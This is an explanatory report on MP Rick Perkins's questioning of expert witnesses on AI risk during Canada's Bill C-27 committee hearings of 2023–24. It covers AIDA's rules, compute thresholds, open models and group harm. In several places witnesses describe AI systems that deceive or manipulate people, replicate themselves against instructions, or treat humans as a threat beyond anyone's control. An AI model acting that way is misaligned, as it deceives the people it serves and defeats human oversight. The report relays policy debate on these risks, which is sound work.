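# Rick Perkins's questions to expert witnesses on AI risk in the Bill C-27 hearings, 2023–24

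## What was the committee studying, and what was Rick Perkins's role?

Rick Perkins is a Canadian Conservative politician who sat in the House of Commons for South Shore—St. Margarets, in Nova Scotia, from September 2021 to April 2025. In October 2022, with his party in opposition, he became its critic for innovation, science and industry, which meant shadowing the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, and leading the party's questioning in that field. He was also a vice-chair of INDU, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, where he questioned AI researchers, technology companies, lawyers and privacy advocates in 2023 and 2024. His background was in business, with an MBA followed by work in financial services, investor relations and retail.

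The committee was studying Bill C-27, a government bill that Champagne introduced in June 2022. The bill was still in committee when it died at the end of the parliamentary session in January 2025. The hearings are therefore mostly a record of arguments over a draft that changed as they went on.

### The bill

Bill C-27 contained three proposed laws, according to the *Bill C-27 summary* from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the department Champagne headed. The Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA) would have rewritten the rules on how businesses collect, use and disclose personal information. A second act would have created a tribunal to hear appeals in privacy cases. The third was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA).

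The House passed the bill at second reading, the vote on its general principle, on 24 April 2023. Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022) lists two votes that day, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112. The bill then went to INDU. Because the bill combined privacy and AI legislation, one panel could cover both subjects within a couple of hours. Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at McGill University, used his five-minute opening statement in February 2024 to make one recommendation for AIDA, one for the CPPA and one for both.

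### What AIDA would have required

The government's original version of AIDA had about forty sections, all included in AGORA's archive copy, *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022). Its main part applied to private business and excluded federal government institutions, as well as products and services under the control of the defence minister or the heads of the two main intelligence agencies. The constitutional basis was trade, so a person was "responsible" for an AI system if, in the course of international or interprovincial commerce, they designed it, developed it, made it available or managed its operation.

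A company selling software for ranking job applicants, for example, would first have had to assess whether the software was a "high-impact system". If it was, the company would have had to set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output, and further measures to monitor whether the first ones worked. It would also have had to keep records, publish a plain-language description of the system on a website, and notify the minister as soon as feasible if use of the system caused material harm or was likely to. A separate duty about anonymized data would have applied whether or not the system was high-impact.

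Much of the bill depended on two definitions. "Harm" meant physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual. "Biased output" meant output that treats someone adversely, without justification, on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits. The bill also defined a high-impact system as one that met criteria "established in regulations", but there were no regulations yet. A seller of hiring software could therefore read the whole bill and still not know whether most of it applied. Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal member of the committee, said in February 2024 that consultations on the regulations would take two years.

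Under the bill, the minister would enforce the rules. He could order a company to hand over its records. If he had reasonable grounds to believe it had broken the rules, he could order an audit at the company's expense, and then order it to fix any problems the audit found. He could also order a company to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The bill allowed the minister to designate a senior official of his department as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, but didn't require him to, and the commissioner would hold only the powers he delegated.

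Regulations would set administrative fines for lesser violations. A company that breached its duties could also be prosecuted. The maximum fine was $10 million or 3% of gross global revenue on indictment (the more serious procedure), and $5 million or 2% on summary conviction, whichever was greater in each case. A company could defend itself by showing that it had exercised due diligence.

Another part of the act created three crimes that applied to any AI system, high-impact or not. The first was using personal information to build or run a system while knowing or believing that the information came from an offence. The second was making a system available while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless about that risk, if the harm then happened. The third was releasing a system with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial loss. A company could be fined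 up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue for these crimes, and an individual could go to prison for up to five years less a day.

### What the minister's amendments changed

Champagne appeared before INDU on 26 September 2023 and described areas where the government might amend the bill. Two days later, opposition members halted the hearing after Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne's opening remarks and passed a motion demanding the draft amendments, as Tech Newsday reported in *Champagne squeezed to produce proposed amendments on privacy, AI bills* (2023). On 3 October, Champagne sent an overview that listed health care, policing, court decisions, employment, content moderation and search among the uses he meant to cover, according to Hemmadi (2023) in *Champagne pledges to spell out types of AI applications*.

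The full wording for AIDA came with a letter of 28 November, along with a guide from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) explaining the reasoning behind it. By then the committee had held ten meetings on the bill. The delay was partly the committee's own choice, because it had agreed in October to wait for the AIDA text until the hearings turned to AI.

The largest change was to "high-impact". A system would now count if at least one of its intended uses could reasonably fall within a schedule of seven:

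1. decisions about employment, from recruitment to dismissal;
2. decisions about whether an individual gets a service, what kind, at what cost and in what order of priority;
3. processing biometric information to identify people (other than confirming someone's identity with their consent) or to assess their behaviour or state of mind;
4. moderating or ranking content on online platforms, including search engines and social media;
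5. health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices under existing law;
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the parties before them;
7. helping police and other peace officers to enforce the law.

The first line of the schedule now covered hiring software. Cabinet could still add, change or delete a class by regulation, after considering the severity of possible harms, the circumstances of the people affected and whether another law already regulated the systems adequately.

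The second change added a category that the original bill did not have, the general-purpose system. The amendments defined this as an AI system designed, or designed to be adapted, for use "in many fields and for many purposes and ...", including those "not contemplated during the system's development". The obvious example is a large language model of the kind behind a chatbot. The definition depends on the range of uses a system is designed for and does not mention its capability or the amount of computation used to train it, so a modest but versatile tool could meet it as easily as the most powerful model.

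Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada justified the category by the scale at which such systems operate, and gave disinformation as its example. Before releasing one for the first time, a company would have had to:

- establish measures for the data used in development;
- assess the adverse impacts of any reasonably foreseeable use, mitigate the risks and test the mitigation;
- build in features for human oversight;
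- prepare a plain-language description of the system's capabilities, limits and risks;
- make best efforts to ensure that the public could recognize its text, images, audio or video as AI-generated;
- have a qualified third party assess its compliance with all of this.

The proposed law would have required a third-party assessment for general-purpose systems but not for high-impact systems, such as software that helps a court decide a case, although regulations could have added that requirement. If a general-purpose system caused serious harm, or if the safeguards against serious harm proved ineffective, its operator would have had to stop it until better safeguards were in place and send a report to the commissioner. A system that was both general-purpose and high-impact would have been subject to both sets of duties.

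The amendments also included a section on machine-learning models, described roughly as digital representations of patterns that an algorithm has found in data. A model is the component of an AI system that makes predictions. Its developer would have had to take measures about training data and bias, and to supply a "model card", a document describing the model. These duties would have applied only to models offered for incorporation into a high-impact system, and not, for example, to a model for sorting seafood.

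The amendments also narrowed the bill, which had originally covered the design and development of AI systems. The duties would now begin only when a system or model went on the market or into commercial use, and the department's guide stated that a company would not have to demonstrate compliance during research and development. That is a significant gap for anyone worried about what a developer might do with a very powerful system before releasing it.

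The commissioner gained the power to demand a company's internal accountability framework and to check the company's view of whether its system fell under the act. With reasonable grounds, the commissioner could also enter business premises, copy data and test systems. The minister could request an audit, but the commissioner had to refuse, with written reasons, if there were no reasonable grounds for it. The commissioner remained an official of the industry department, however, and the minister kept the power to order a system shut down.

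The amendments left parts of the bill unchanged. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), a marked-up copy by the law firm Deeth Williams Wall, shows the definition of harm still limited to individuals. None of the minister's motions changed the maximum fines, which were tied to section numbers that now contained the new duties. Many duties were still to be carried out "in accordance with the regulations", so the amendments made it much clearer which systems the law would cover than what compliance would involve.

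### How the hearings worked

According to the Parliament of Canada's list, INDU held 21 meetings on the bill to hear witnesses between 26 September 2023 and 14 February 2024, and 13 more meetings between April and September 2024. By mid-April the committee was in clause-by-clause review, in which members debate and vote on each clause and amendment.

On the last day of the first group, Turnbull counted 86 witnesses, 20 meetings and 59 written briefs, according to *Evidence of meeting #111 for Industry, Science and Technology* on openparliament.ca, a website that republishes parliamentary transcripts. He was answering complaints about thin consultation, so he had a reason to want large numbers, but the official list does show exactly 20 meetings before that day's. Not all of them were full sittings on the bill. *Minutes of Proceedings, Meeting 107* (2024), from the House of Commons Standing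 Committee on Industry and Technology, shows that on 31 January 2024 the committee started at 5:47 p.m., elected a vice-chair, heard three AI and privacy witnesses, and by 7:06 had moved on to an unrelated study of a federal technology fund.

Each witness or organization typically had five minutes for an opening statement, and then members took timed turns asking questions. On 5 and 7 February the chair, Joël Lightbound, gave Perkins the first turn, with six minutes for both questions and answers. With four witnesses, that left about ninety seconds for each if he wanted to hear from them all. The committee's *Evidence, Number 109* (2024) shows one way he dealt with the limit, which was to ask Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in turn for a yes or no.

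Witnesses often ran out of time for longer answers, so a short answer in these transcripts is weak evidence that the witness had nothing more to say. On 14 February, Perkins used part of his turn on the technology fund, until Turnbull objected and the chair directed him back to the bill. He then had time for only one substantial question to Jim Balsillie, founder of the Centre for Digital Rights, and one short follow-up. Balsillie replied with two sentences before the chair called the next member.

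Parliament calls the transcripts the "Evidence" and describes them as "edited and revised", so they are reliable on substance but not word for word. The English version translates remarks made in French. Some web copies omit the speakers' names, but the PDF versions keep them. Meeting 106 opened on 11 January 2024 as an emergency session on cellphone prices, for which Perkins had written the motion, and did not close until 29 January. As a result, some places give 11 January as the date for AI witnesses who appeared on the 29th, including Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto and Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada.

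Committee members use their turns to summarize, argue and pass on what others have told them, as well as to ask questions, and Perkins often did several of these at once. He began his turn on 5 February, recorded in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 108* (2024), with an account of the bill's history. He told the witnesses that the bill would originally have regulated "only" high-impact systems, which the government would define later by regulation, and that there was now a schedule, plus new categories for machine learning and general-purpose AI.

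His summary was close, but "only" was an overstatement, because the anonymized-data duty and the criminal offences had always applied more broadly. He also made the machine-learning category sound more separate than it was. He then said he thought much business AI was harmless process work, and asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio whether the general-purpose category had become too broad.

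## What did he ask about general-purpose AI and catastrophic risk?

### The exchange with Bailey and Tessari L'Allié

On 29 January 2024 Perkins questioned two witnesses who seemed to disagree about whether AI could lead to catastrophe. Todd Bailey was general counsel of Scale AI, a Canadian organization that funds business AI projects (not the American data company of the same name), and Wyatt Tessari L'Allié ran the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 106* (2024), Perkins described one position as saying that AI was "just advanced math" and the other as saying that it "could end humanity within two to five years" if it became smarter than people. He asked how the committee should balance the two.

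Perkins's account of Bailey's view was about right. In his opening statement, reproduced in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #106 for Industry, Science and Technology*, Bailey called AI "still just math that makes predictions based on data" and asked members not to legislate out of fear.

With Tessari L'Allié, Perkins ran two claims together. The two to five years were for human-level AI, which Tessari L'Allié said many leading experts expected "in as little as" that time. He added that engineers at the leading labs put the chance of it arriving in 2024 at 5% to 10%. He gave no date for the end of humanity. His case for danger was a separate argument about what could follow once AI surpassed people:

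- If a human can design or use weapons of mass destruction, a smarter system can too, and the wrong people could use it to do so.
- A smarter system can out-compete people, so if an accident or poor design led one to treat humans as a threat, nobody could stop it.

He quoted a 2023 statement by AI experts about the risk of extinction, so Perkins didn't invent the theme. Perkins also kept the words "could" and "if", but he presented the earliest date for a technology as a date for a catastrophe.

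Bailey replied that he thought there was "a consensus" among experts that "world-ending risk" was maybe 20 or 30 years away, which left time to regulate. He named no experts, and other testimony makes a consensus hard to believe. Gillian Hadfield, on the same panel, had just asked for the bill to address "potentially catastrophic risk" from large models. Eight weeks earlier, Jérémie Harris, co-founder of Gladstone AI, had told the committee that researchers at the leading labs thought risks on the scale of weapons of mass destruction were possible by 2026 (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 101*, 2023). Both men had a professional reason to lean the way they did, since Harris's company works on AI safety and Bailey's organization promotes AI adoption.

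Most of Bailey's answer was about industry. He wanted Canadian companies to have a part in these decisions, and he worried about rules that would lock in the current leaders. He pointed out that hundreds of open-source language models come from people and companies that may have no staff to handle regulation.

Tessari L'Allié didn't think the two positions necessarily contradicted each other, since the bill was meant to help the harmless kinds of AI develop. On timing, he said that the computing power, data and money going into AI were all growing exponentially, as was the efficiency of the algorithms. He compared this to COVID, which seemed insignificant for a long time and then suddenly became significant.

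That argument has a gap, because computing power, data and money are inputs, and inputs can grow exponentially while results improve more slowly. But he also said that nobody could predict the future, and concluded that a government has to be ready for a fast arrival. Even without a reliable forecast, a modest probability of a fast arrival is enough to support that conclusion.

### Scope, China and Russia

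Perkins then turned to the minister's amendments. He said the new general-purpose category "seems like just about everything that would come in AI" and that it gave the minister "total regulatory power". He asked whether the amended bill covered almost everything, and whether the witnesses agreed with the list of high-impact uses. "Total" overstated the minister's power, given the commissioner's new powers, though the commissioner was still one of the minister's officials.

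Bailey declined to judge the drafting, except to say that businesses had to be able to understand it. He thought the government should set up the commissioner's office quickly because nobody yet agreed on what the rules should be. Later, answering the Liberal member Tony Van Bynen, he objected that the health care class could include software for scheduling operating rooms, and that the services class might make the "entire ecosystem" high-impact because all technology is a service of some sort. On the second point he misread the schedule, which covered decisions about access to services, not the services themselves.

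Tessari L'Allié's answer was nearly the opposite of what Perkins's question suggested. He called the inclusion of general-purpose systems "very good" but thought the bill still left out too much. He wanted the schedule to list not just uses but also dangerous capabilities, such as a system's ability to improve itself autonomously or copy itself onto other people's computers. He also wanted the law to cover open-source releases, government, the military, and research and development. The amendments left out research and development, which he wanted included because someone can steal or misuse a very advanced system once it exists, and accidents can happen before any product goes on sale.

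Perkins called his last question that day "more philosophical". He said China and Russia, and maybe Iran, were spending enormous sums on AI and had "a very different moral compass", and he asked how democracies should deal with that. Jonathan Horowitz of the International Committee of the Red Cross answered that international humanitarian law already sets minimum rules for everyone in armed conflict. The answer was limited because Perkins had also asked about companies, privacy and deepfakes, and because having a law doesn't ensure that states will obey it.

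Tessari L'Allié said that China was ahead of Canada in regulating AI. He argued that China's government depends on control and so has its own reasons to fear systems that don't follow instructions. His example was a chatbot departing from the party line. That is more a censorship problem than a safety problem, but a government worried about censorship might also cooperate on safety. The chair stopped Perkins, who was three minutes over time, as he began a question about the United Kingdom.

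Conservative member Brad Vis raised the same worry a week later. Yoshua Bengio told him that Canada should prepare countermeasures against what Chinese organizations might do, but that this was perhaps a matter for national security spending rather than this law.

### Bengio and the seafood company

Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of the AI institute Mila, appeared on 5 February. He said that he and many other leaders in the field had shortened their estimates for the arrival of AGI, meaning machines as capable as humans across a broad range of intellectual tasks. People had once thought it decades or even centuries away. He now believed that superhuman AI could come within two decades, "and even possibly in the next few years", and he said that nobody was ready for the early end of that range.

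According to the records of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, Perkins asked a witness whether the general-purpose category went too far. He gave the example of a company in his electoral district that was training AI to tell a scallop from a surf clam. "If I'm reading it right", he said, even that would count as general-purpose.

"No," Bengio said. General-purpose systems could be the most dangerous if someone misused them, and their possible harms were the most uncertain. He also expected that if the law demanded more oversight of general systems, developers would have a reason to build specialized ones, which are what most users in business, science and medicine want anyway. Developers can even narrow a large language model until it only knows about some specific questions, which makes it "much more innocuous". By that reasoning, the scallop sorter is the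 kind of AI Bengio wanted to encourage, although he didn't mention it in his answer.

Perkins used the example again two days later, when he questioned Amazon and Microsoft at the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. He added that the software also worked out which way a shellfish should face before it entered the shucking machine. If other companies bought the software, he said, it "would fall under general purpose". He asked Amanda Craig of Microsoft whether any AI would fall outside the definition. Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services answered first, saying that the same technology can be high-risk in one setting and low-risk in another, and that the rules should depend on the risk. Craig agreed and said the definition could cover "quite a broad swath of technology", but neither witness told Perkins whether it covered the seafood software.

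Under the text of the amendments, the shellfish sorter was not a general-purpose system. Such a system had to be meant for many fields and purposes, and the sorter has one field and roughly one purpose. Selling it to ten more processors wouldn't change that. It didn't match any of the seven high-impact classes either. If the company built the sorter on a general image-recognition model, that model's developer could have had duties, but the sorter itself would still have been a specialized system.

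A different example would have supported Perkins's case better. The definition did not depend on a system's capability. A small firm selling a modest toolkit that customers could adapt to recognize anything from shellfish to cracked bricks might well have been covered, and so had to pay for a third-party assessment before release. Craig's answer fits that firm much better than the seafood company.

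### The safeguards Bengio wanted

Bengio supported the bill, even an imperfect version of it, and asked for three additions.

The first was a registry that would start as soon as the law passed, without waiting for detailed regulations. Developers of systems above a certain level of capability would give the government their safety assessments and details of their safety and security measures. A regulator would use that information to set requirements for future permits. Bengio wanted the companies that spend billions on these systems, not taxpayers, to bear the burden of showing that the systems are safe.

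His second addition was to list national-security risks and threats to society among the high-impact classes. His examples were AI that could help someone design cyberattacks or weapons, deceive and manipulate people at least as well as a human can, or replicate itself against instructions. In a later answer, he said the law should forbid companies from improving AI to the point where it influences people better than another person could.

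The third was to make developers register a system and demonstrate its safety before they finished training it, and again before deployment. This would have filled much of the gap Tessari L'Allié had described to Perkins. When the Bloc Québécois member Jean-Denis Garon compared the idea to drug approval, Bengio agreed and said society already treats bridges and trains this way.

Hadfield had also asked for a registry, a confidential one listing the models companies had built and each model's size, known capabilities and training data. When Garon described the idea to Foster, Foster said a registry would not be effective because the only way to know whether a model suits a particular use is to test it on that use. That is a good point about product quality, but Hadfield wanted the registry because governments had no view of which large models existed. Foster also called some of the existential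 risk "very theoretical" and preferred to work on present problems, such as models that make things up.

Perkins did not ask Bengio about any of these proposals. He asked the whole panel for the high-level principles he thought were missing from the bill, but his time ran out after one witness had replied. Bengio returned to the question during Ryan Turnbull's turn. He said one principle should be that legal products must not easily lead to major harm, such as a national-security threat. He said disinformation was the most immediate danger and AI-assisted cyberattacks might follow a year or two later. He also mentioned help with new weapons.

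### Regulating by computing power

At the end of the 7 February meeting, the chair gave Perkins one more minute, and he used it to ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI). He said he had met with an earlier witness who thought the bill gave no authority to regulate on the basis of computing power. He asked whether the committee should add it, but did not give his own view.

Perkins didn't name the witness. He may have meant Harris, who had asked in December for a level of computing power above which nobody could develop a model without first proving that it would lack certain dangerous capabilities. Bengio had also proposed a compute threshold on 5 February, when answering Perkins's Conservative colleague Bernard Généreux.

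The transcript gives Bengio's threshold as 10²⁶ operations "per second". That must be a slip by Bengio, the interpreter or the transcriber. He said his figure matched the American one, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations in total over a model's training. A 100-day training run that uses 10²⁶ operations averages about 10¹⁹ per second, so the transcript's threshold, read literally, would be roughly nine million times that rate. The order did contain a per-second figure, 10²⁰, but it applied to the capacity of computing clusters.

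John Weigelt, Microsoft Canada's technology officer, advised Perkins against a measure based on computing power, saying that small language models were improving and open-source developers were building very powerful systems. He told Perkins to "look at capabilities instead." Bailey had made a related objection on 29 January, that companies would gather just below any threshold, like liquor stores at the border of a dry county. He also thought smaller models could cause some of the same harms, or worse.

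These weaknesses are real, but a capability test can't be run until someone has built the model. Harris told the committee that there was no known way to predict which abilities would emerge as developers scaled a system up, and that GPT-4's ability to deceive people had surprised the researchers who made it. Before a training run starts, however, a developer does know roughly how much computing power it will use. Bengio's proposal used both measures, with computing power as a simple starting point and a regulator free to change the criteria as the science and the misuse developed. He thought it would separate the potentially risky systems from the 99.9% that posed no national-security risk.

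A threshold would also have addressed much of Perkins's complaint about breadth. If the general-purpose duties had applied only above 10²⁶ operations, the small toolkit seller would have been exempt from them. Perkins raised the two ideas at the same meeting but did not connect them.

### Making models widely available

On 14 February Perkins asked Jim Balsillie what would result from making this technology "widely available for anyone to use". He said a Microsoft scientist, "Mr. Rashid", had shared an early learning model, and he cited Mark Zuckerberg's statement that Meta would make its next generation of AI available. He didn't say whether he thought wide availability was good or bad.

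According to openparliament.ca, Balsillie said that Meta's kind of openness was only "sort of open" because it locks users into the company's tools. He warned against focusing on language models when other algorithms had been manipulating children for years, and he said Canada had to think about its own computing infrastructure. He did not discuss what a malicious person might do with a freely available model.

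Harris had said in December that, on his reading, he could train a model that designs and carries out crippling malware attacks, publish it for anyone to download, and still comply with AIDA. He argued that if publishing instructions for a bioweapon is illegal, publishing a model that will produce them for a few hundred dollars should be too. He somewhat overstated the gap, because AIDA's offence of knowingly or recklessly releasing a harmful system might have applied. But that offence punishes someone after the damage, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

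Other witnesses described benefits of open AI that restrictions would reduce. Elissa Strome, who ran Canada's national AI strategy at the research organization CIFAR, said that developers release much of their AI openly and that Canada gets significant value from it. Rachel Curran of Meta said that open research leads to better and more responsible systems. Neither claim rebuts Harris's proposal to restrict only "dangerously powerful" models. It would have been useful for Balsillie, or anyone else, to tell Perkins which models should count as dangerously powerful.

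### The timelines in late 2026

The forecasts that Perkins heard, or that his committee heard before him, were about different events, so they conflict less than they seem to.

| Witness | Date of testimony | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | 5 December 2023 | Risk on the scale of weapons of mass destruction | Possible by 2026 |
| Tessari L'Allié | 29 January 2024 | Human-level AI | As early as 2026 to 2029, citing many experts |
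| Bailey | 29 January 2024 | World-ending risk | About 2044 to 2054 |
| Bengio | 5 February 2024 | Superhuman AI | By about 2044, possibly within a few years |

By December 2026 the strongest AI systems were solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and they often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They were still unreliable at some things that people find easy, so the human-level AI that Tessari L'Allié described, better than people "in all domains", had not arrived. Its absence in 2024 was consistent with the 5% to 10% chance forecast for that year, and the window he gave runs until January 2029.

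Bailey's date is harder to judge, because he was forecasting a catastrophe and none has happened. His conclusion that there was time looks weaker now, because it depended on the dangerous systems being decades away, and capabilities have moved much closer to the early end of Bengio's range than to 2044. Perkins confused the arrival of human-level AI with the end of humanity, but on the evidence of late 2026 he was right to think legislators had to take "two to five years" seriously.

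## What did he ask about harms to people and about online content?

### Group harm

On 5 February 2024, after Bengio told him that the general-purpose category did not go too far, Perkins turned to Ignacio Cofone, a McGill law professor who had just told the committee that AIDA needed a better definition of harm. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, Perkins said that witnesses "from Jim Balsillie on" had complained that the bill ignored group harms and group risks to privacy. When he asked what Cofone would add, Cofone gave a clear answer.

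Group harm is harm to a community or society that is hard to trace to one injured person. Subsection 5(1) of AIDA defined harm only in terms of individuals. Cofone gave the example of a biased system that allocates jobs. He said it is very hard to know whether a particular applicant missed out because of the bias, but much easier to see that the system is biased against a group.

For example, suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women with equal qualifications apply, and the software shortlists 100 of the men but only 60 of the women. Anyone who sees the totals can tell that something is wrong. About 40 of the 940 rejected women lost a place because of the bias, but nobody can tell which ones. Each woman can show only about a 4% chance that she was one of them, which wouldn't be enough to win in court.

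The example explains group harm better than it shows a gap in the bill, because AIDA dealt with bias separately in the next subsection, as Cofone acknowledged. Companies would have had to assess and mitigate the risk of biased output as well as the risk of harm. The narrow definition of harm still mattered for the duty to notify the minister, which in the original bill depended on material harm. A company with biased hiring software could have argued that it knew of no individual who had suffered any.

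Cofone's other examples had no such fallback. He mentioned misinformation that polarizes voters, the misrepresentation of minorities, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy used Facebook data for political campaigns. No single voter can prove an injury from any of these.

Cofone wanted the committee to amend subsection 5(1) to cover harm to groups and communities, including harm to democracy, and "dignitary" harms, such as those that come from misrepresentation. The European Union's AI Act, which was close to adoption, considered harm to a "plurality of persons", and the Canadian government's own directive on automated decisions referred to "individuals or communities". Cofone offered to suggest wording. Perkins replied that he very much looked forward to seeing the draft, without saying whether he would support it.

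The committee already had a draft of this kind from the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund, a charity that works for equality in law. In September 2023 it had proposed adding phrases such as "identifiable group" and "group or collective" to the same section. Kristen Thomasen, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, presented the charity's case on 28 November (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 099*, 2023). Her example was an eating disorder clinic whose front-line workers voted to unionize and then lost their jobs to a chatbot. AIDA would have recognized the lost wages, but not the harm to other workers considering organizing.

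Thomasen also pointed out a difficulty with her own proposal. Preventing harm from AI calls for a broad definition of harm, but AIDA seemed to rest partly on Parliament's power over criminal law, and criminal penalties should apply only above a high threshold. A company facing a fine of 3% of its revenue would want to know what "harm to democracy" meant. One solution would be to define harm broadly for the duties to assess and mitigate risk, and narrowly for the offences.

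Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer on the same panel, objected for a different reason. He said algorithms discriminate because their training data reflects existing discrimination, so the Canadian Human Rights Commission should deal with both kinds of discrimination. That would work for hiring but would do little about disinformation, which usually isn't discrimination.

### Privacy and consent

Cofone also wanted the CPPA to explicitly treat inferences about a person as personal information, since software can now guess someone's ethnicity or politics from their coffee orders or the music they play. Perkins did not pursue this. His privacy questions in the autumn of 2023 were mostly about what a business could do with people's data without asking them.

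On 17 October he questioned Mark Schaan, a senior official in Champagne's department, about the CPPA's purpose clause, which recognized both an individual's right of privacy and an organization's need to collect and use personal data. Champagne had promised to make privacy a fundamental right, and Perkins wanted to know which words would change. Schaan said the drafters would probably insert the word "fundamental" and leave the rest unchanged (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 089*, 2023).

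Perkins objected that the clause would still give the two sides equal importance. Schaan said it would recognize business needs, "but not at the expense of the fundamental right". Perkins pointed out that those words would not be in the bill. Schaan cited the end of the clause, which limited organizations to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

Perkins had the stronger argument, because a court would interpret the clause itself, not an official's explanation of it. He also told Schaan that the Privacy Commissioner wanted the right to take priority over business needs. But giving the two equal status may have mattered less than he suggested. Sookman later told the committee that courts balance even constitutional rights against other interests, and that a separate section on appropriate purposes would override everything else in the act.

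Two weeks later Perkins raised section 35 of the CPPA with Lorraine Krugel of the Canadian Bankers Association. He read out part of it, which would let an organization disclose personal information without a person's "knowledge or consent" for statistics, study or research. He said that the existing law limited this to scholarly work and that the new wording opened it to any organization.

Krugel replied that the association had made no recommendation on the section, and asked what the concern was. She wasn't sure banks would want to use it for internal research. Perkins told her "as a former bank marketer" he would exploit it "very well", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #93 for Industry, Science and Technology*. The chair ended the meeting moments later.

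Perkins was arguing from his own career here, which he rarely did, and his point about the missing word "scholarly" was sound. Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada made much the same point two days later, saying that the bill did not limit who could use the data for research, or where in the world. But Perkins left out the section's conditions. The research had to be impossible without the disclosure, getting consent had to be impracticable, and the organization had to inform the Privacy Commissioner beforehand. A marketing department would have struggled to meet all three. The section also covered disclosure to others, so Krugel's remark about internal research didn't really answer him.

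On 2 November he asked about the terms of service of the video-call company Zoom. He said Zoom was claiming the right to transcribe and own everything people said, and that it could change its terms just by posting new ones online. "Own" was too strong, since the terms that made news that summer gave Zoom a broad licence to use customers' content, but not ownership of it. Perkins asked only about consent, although the public argument had been about training AI on people's calls.

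John Lawford of the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, a consumer group, told Perkins that under the existing law a company must get consent again if it changes its purpose for using personal information. Section 18 of the CPPA would let a business skip consent for ordinary business activities, or where it had a "legitimate interest", and leave the customer to complain afterwards. Lawford wanted the whole section removed, and Perkins checked that he meant all of it.

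The Liberal member Iqwinder Gaheer later countered that the exception for business activities applied only if a reasonable person would expect the use, and never if the purpose was to influence someone's behaviour or decisions. Lawford answered that a business would describe its coupons as a benefit, and that a customer who found them creepy could no longer simply refuse consent. The safeguards were real, but they replaced the customer's own choice with a judgement about what customers in general expect.

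### How far he pressed witnesses on AI harms

Perkins asked civil liberties groups and lawyers very little about harm from AI. At the 2 November meeting, he first asked whether privacy should rank above an organization's needs. Daniel Konikoff of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association replied that the biggest weakness was that the fundamental right to privacy did not extend to AIDA (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 094*, 2023). Perkins did not follow up on AI and asked about Zoom instead.

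Other witnesses on the panel had raised harms that Perkins could have asked about. Yuka Sai, a lawyer who appeared with Lawford, called AI "rocket fuel for discrimination". Sam Andrey, who ran the Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, said that AIDA's definition of harm would miss election interference, environmental damage and collective harm to children. Perkins did not ask about Andrey's argument, which Cofone also made three months later.

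Perkins also did not question Thomasen on 28 November. He instead asked Sookman which guiding principles AIDA lacked, and Sookman recommended some from a British private member's bill, including transparency, risk mitigation and keeping the burdens of rules in proportion to their benefits. Perkins then asked one more question, about innovation, and used his remaining time for a motion on the federal technology fund.

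He pressed harder on 7 December, when he spent his whole six-minute turn questioning Bianca Wylie, a partner at the consultancy Digital Public who wanted the committee to strike AIDA from the bill. He said the bill covered only the highest level of harm, and asked whether there were other levels. This description was already out of date because the minister's amendments nine days earlier had added general-purpose systems. Wylie rejected the idea of levels. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 102* (2023), she said that harm always depends on context, and that data that is safe with your doctor can be dangerous in someone else's hands.

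Perkins then said that AIDA did not mention human rights or personal privacy and would create a "super agency" in Ottawa, and he asked for an alternative. He was wrong about the omissions, because AIDA defined biased output by reference to the Canadian Human Rights Act and one of its offences concerned unlawfully obtained personal information. Wylie suggested asking the departments that already oversee banking, health care and cars what problems they were seeing, and writing new rules only where the existing ones failed.

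This has the advantage that a bank regulator knows what a bad loan decision looks like. Ashley Casovan, who had led work on the federal directive on automated decisions, agreed that sectors needed their own rules but thought that some systems would fall between them. A system used in health care, for example, might raise both patient safety and consumer protection questions, and she wanted one point of accountability. Wylie herself mentioned a comparison of AI to asbestos, which can be in things without anyone knowing. People who are unaware that software has harmed them won't know which department to call.

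His last question to Wylie was why Canada was trying to regulate computing power when nobody in the world had done so. AIDA set no limits on computing power, and five weeks earlier President Biden's executive order had introduced a reporting threshold based on it. Perkins may have meant computing in general, which would have been closer to the truth. Wylie answered that investors wanted somewhere to put their money. That may explain some of the enthusiasm for AI, but governments also had harms to respond to. Ana Brandusescu, a McGill researcher on the same panel, had mentioned false arrests. Alexandre Shee, an AI executive, had described a 15-year-old in Pakistan who trained AI models for as little as one cent a task. Perkins did not ask about either during his turn.

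### Content moderation and Bill C-11

On 7 February 2024, Perkins questioned Rachel Curran of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The minister's list of high-impact uses included moderating and ranking content on online platforms. Perkins asked whether including these uses was a "backdoor way to do Bill C-11", and Curran said yes.

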